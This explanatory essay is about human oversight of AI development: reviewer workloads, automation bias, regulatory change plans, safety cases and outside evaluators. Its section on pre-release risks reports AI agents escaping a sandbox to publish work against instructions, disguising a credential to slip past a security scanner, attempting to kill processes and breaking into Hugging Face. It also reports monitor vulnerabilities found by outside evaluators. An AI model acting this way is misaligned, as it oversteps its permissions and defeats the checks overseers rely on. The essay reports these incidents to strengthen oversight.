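| Experiment | Whether to keep a change | All earlier attempts, with data versions and seeds | Engineer | Before other experiments build on it |
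| Training with tools | Whether to continue the run | A live record of the model's actions | Engineer on duty | Before the model reaches outside systems |
| Candidate | Which version goes forward | Results on sealed test data | A colleague of the engineer | Before staff start using it |
| Internal use | What staff may let it do | Records of whole sessions | Head of safety | Before it gets real permissions |
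| Public release | Whether to enlarge the rollout | Testers' objections, A/B results and reports of harm | Product manager | Before the next group of users gets it |
| Automatic update | Whether to retrain | Input checks and recent labels | Engineer on duty | Before faulty records enter the training data |
| Single reply | Whether to send it | The email and the customer's record | Support agent | Before the customer receives it |

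The last useful moment to intervene often comes before anyone can see harm. When labels are delayed, for example, the bank's engineer would have to stop retraining because of a suspicious input, two weeks before proof arrives. She therefore needs permission to pause retraining on weak evidence, and her manager has to accept that some pauses will be unnecessary.

### Forty changes and one reviewer

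Even a reviewer with full authority can run out of time. Suppose agents propose 40 changes a day to the email system. A reviewer spends 20 minutes on each and has six hours a day for reviews, so she handles 18. The backlog grows by 22 changes a day and reaches 220 after ten working days. A change that arrives then will wait about 12 working days (220 ÷ 18). If changes go live before she reviews them, she will be judging code that later changes have already altered.

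The company has four main options:

| Option | Changes she or her colleagues read each day | Changes nobody reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire two more reviewers | 40 | 0 | Costs three salaries, and agents can outgrow the team again |
| Read a random sample | 18 | 22 | Misses more than half of one-off faults |
| Read the riskiest changes | 18 | 22 | Misses faults that look harmless |
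| Accept only 18 changes a day | 18 | 0 | Delays or loses 22 other changes |

Hiring one extra reviewer isn't enough, because two people can handle only 36 changes a day and the backlog would still grow by four a day. Three people can handle 54, so they would clear the 220 waiting changes in about 16 days. But if the agents then doubled their output to 80 changes a day, the company would need five reviewers to keep up.

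Random sampling works well for faults that keep coming back. The reviewer has an 18 in 40, or 45%, chance of reading any given change. If agents make the same kind of mistake once a day for five days, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.55⁵) of seeing at least one case. Sampling works less well for a single serious fault, such as a change that deletes customer records, because she has a 55% chance of missing it.

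Ranking by risk improves those odds if the ranking is good. The company could put changes to refunds or personal data at the top and changes to a button's colour at the bottom. If the top 18 include 80% of the faulty changes, the reviewer sees that 80% for the same amount of work. However, she learns nothing about the faults lower on the list. She could instead read the top 14 changes and a random four of the other 26, which would at least show over time whether faulty changes are being ranked too low.

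Slowing the cycle makes sense when a bad change costs much more than a good one gains. Suppose 39 of every 40 unreviewed changes gain the company $50 each and the other does damage. Releasing all 40 without review is worthwhile only if the damage costs less than 39 × $50 = $1,950. The company might take that chance with the layout of the inbox, but it should hold back changes to the refund system until someone can read them.

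A fifth option is to spend nine minutes on each change instead of 20. The reviewer would then get through all 40 and clear the backlog, but her review might lose much of its value.

### When people check a machine

A reviewer with nine minutes per change will probably rely on the summary or recommendation that comes with it. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which can lead them to accept a wrong answer or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

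In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced did worst. Professional training therefore reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Adding an AI checker can make a review worse because of automation bias. Suppose 100 changes include five faulty ones, and a reviewer working alone catches four. The company adds a checker that flags three of the five. If she examines the other changes as carefully as before, she catches 80% of the remaining two faults, which brings the average total to 4.6. If she trusts the checker and catches only 20% of the faults it missed, the average total falls to 3.4. In this example, the checker helps only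 if she catches more than half of the faults it missed.

People don't always defer to software, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault caused software to display some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, probably in part because they had other information about the families. An engineer who reads only an agent's account of its own experiment has no independent information to check it against.

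Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm's recommendation is wrong. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, with the public able to review both.

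The hotline study partly answers Green's criticism by showing that people can sometimes catch errors that matter. Another answer is that the criticism applies mainly to people who approve individual decisions. People deciding whether to release a whole version have more time and can ask for new tests. But they can also trust a reassuring number too much, as when OpenAI put good A/B results ahead of its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

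The email company has a practical way to gather the evidence Green demands. Each day, a colleague could hide one change with a known fault among the 18 that the reviewer reads, and make sure it never goes live. If she catches 12 out of 20 of these, her detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of 21 points. Even this rough estimate is better than assuming that she catches everything. She could also write down her verdict before seeing the AI checker's, so that the company can see how often the checker changes her mind and whether it should have.

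### Can users do the overseeing?

Users often see a mistake before any reviewer does, and there are far more users than reviewers. When the head of support drags a misfiled email into the right folder, she knows the correct answer and acts within seconds. These are good reasons to use fast correction as a form of oversight, since it lets people who can judge the result act on it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company uses to pause a model's session when the model seems to be bypassing a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

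However, each user sees only a few outputs, and some faults are visible only across many. Suppose 1,000 customers each read five replies a week, and one reply in 500 contains a false promise. About ten customers a week will see one, and each may take it for an isolated slip. If three of them complain and the same engineer sees all three complaints, she has a pattern to investigate. Other faults don't show up in any single reply. If the model offers refunds to 60% of customers who write fluent English and 45% of those who don't, no customer can discover this from their own replies.

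Users also adapt to a model's limits, and they may not know that their clicks are training it. Their interests can differ from other people's. A programmer who has waited six hours for an agent to finish a task has a good reason to press "continue", even if the agent is trying to enter the server of someone who has no say in that decision. So it makes sense to let users correct their own results immediately, but a company still needs someone who collects their reports and can stop the version for everyone.

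### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have a similar timing problem. If they approve one version of a medical program, they still know little about a version that the company retrains next month. But if every retraining needs a new approval, the company may keep using an outdated model.

The European Union's AI Act deals with this in three articles about *high-risk systems*, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions:

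- Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers can remain aware of it.
- Article 43(4) requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after they reach the market, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial.
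- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Article 14 is open to Green's objection, because people who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. Articles 43(4) and 72 depend less on one person's attention. Under them, the provider states in advance what may change and later checks what did.

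The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. In machine learning terms, the FDA approves part of the model space instead of a single model.

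Suppose a program flags possible bleeding on adults' brain scans. It finds 92% of bleeds and correctly clears 88% of healthy scans. Its plan could draw the line like this:

| Proposed change | Possible under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from two named scanner brands | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Adjust the alert threshold within a stated range | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
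| Use the program on children | No, this needs a new submission |
| Recommend a treatment | No, this needs a new submission |

Suppose the plan requires every new version to find at least 92% of bleeds and clear at least 86% of healthy scans, on 500 scans the developers haven't seen. Each version must also find at least 88% of bleeds on each scanner brand. After retraining, the program finds 188 of 200 bleeds (94%) and clears 261 of 300 healthy scans (87%). But on one of the new brands, it finds only 42 of 50 bleeds (84%). The company can't release this version, although it meets both overall targets.

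Such a plan works best when people can list the changes they expect and the tests that would reveal a bad one, as they can when retraining a model on a new scanner's images. They can't do this for an agent that can rewrite any part of a training program, because its useful changes may be the ones nobody listed. A company could still approve limits on the agent's behaviour in advance, such as which data it may use and which systems it may contact.

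### Before the public release

A regulator that looks only at products on the market can miss risks that arise during development. OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. While staff were using it under monitoring and with limited access, it did things that the company's existing tests hadn't covered.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox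 blocked them.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. This leak was fairly harmless and even useful to the other contestants. If confidential data had leaked the same way, the result would have been much worse, and a review on the day of public release couldn't have undone it.

In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access credential to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into disguised pieces so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. A reviewer who approved each action separately could have missed the purpose of the whole sequence. OpenAI therefore paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the entire session. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

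Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low in severity. One of these was a command that would have tried to end every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out. A more cautious reviewer might have rated it more severe, since luck prevented the damage. OpenAI also had to test its repairs on failures it already knew about, so the replay can't show how well they handle new ones.

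That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In response, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and containment at all stages of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

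These limits allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, about as long as the model in the speedrun needed to escape. Whether that is fast enough depends on how early in the hour the monitor detects a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It also reports that in a new incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

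The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI hadn't designed the monitor around it. The model had already reached the internet, so the case also shows that monitoring can limit an escape without preventing it. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company now bars internet access while training its most advanced models.

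Formal company rules are only partly catching up with these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to externally released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

### Making a case before training continues

In other dangerous industries, a company may have to argue that its system is safe before operating it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might report that a model escaped in none of 200 test trials. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those trials resemble real use and what would happen if the model escaped anyway. *Safety cases for frontier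 AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

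OpenAI's guidelines cover both technology and management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals for tamper-proof records of agents' actions and an alert that can page someone and pause a run automatically. Graders also shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the management steps, including recording dissent, preparing for a rollback, and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

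Those approvals would move a decision from the end of development to a point where stopping still prevents harm. But all three people work for the company that wants the model. thezvi would add the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. He would also count a model's attempt to break a rule as an incident, even if something blocks the attempt. This would give reviewers more warnings to learn from, much as airlines learn from near misses. The guidelines also cover only part of the problem because, as The Indian Express points out, they deal with reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external use.

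By November, OpenAI said it had put much of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review for a model to move from research to internal use and then to public release, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. This is the company's own account, so it doesn't show how demanding the reviews are or how often they stop a model.

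### Have the laboratories let outsiders in?

Outside evaluators could check such claims. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The two companies have since carried out these pledges to different degrees.

Anthropic began with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR the only evaluator at the highest. Groups at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

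OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in the summer with the safety groups METR and Redwood Research. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four evaluators. The table compares the terms of the main arrangements.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Since October 2026 | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information |
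| OpenAI, METR and Redwood | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | A broad summary, with removals the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, within agreed limits | Four months | Two reports, which may explain the effect of removals |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Tests of model behaviour, with some unreleased models | Six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |

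CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that even in the short summer pilot, the two researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The findings are a good argument for outside access, since OpenAI relied on this monitoring and its own staff hadn't closed the gaps.

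The November agreements have narrower aims than the pledge suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

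thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack, there are limits on which employees they can talk to, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so. On these terms, OpenAI has started a programme of outside assessments but hasn't yet matched Anthropic's offer.

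Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Their letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't show how widespread the fear is. An evaluator could interview staff in private to find out, but under Apollo's terms, for instance, the company would have some control over publishing the answers.

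Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses of its own. The company also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An evaluator that hopes for more business may hesitate to publish bad news. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from METR's November report on AI research at the company, a broader right than the one announced in October. Later reports will be a better test of the new terms.

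Six people are also short of time, like the reviewer with 40 changes a day. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they can't read everything. They could be more effective by randomly sampling training runs and checking whether the company's own monitors and reviewers had caught the problems in them.

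The evaluators can examine models, judge them and publish their findings, but the companies still decide whether to stop. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a common rule for that decision, under which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross set levels of capability. At the first level, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve.

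To define the levels, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so a limit based on it could trigger a review long before release. But InfoCom cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open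 who would enforce the limits.
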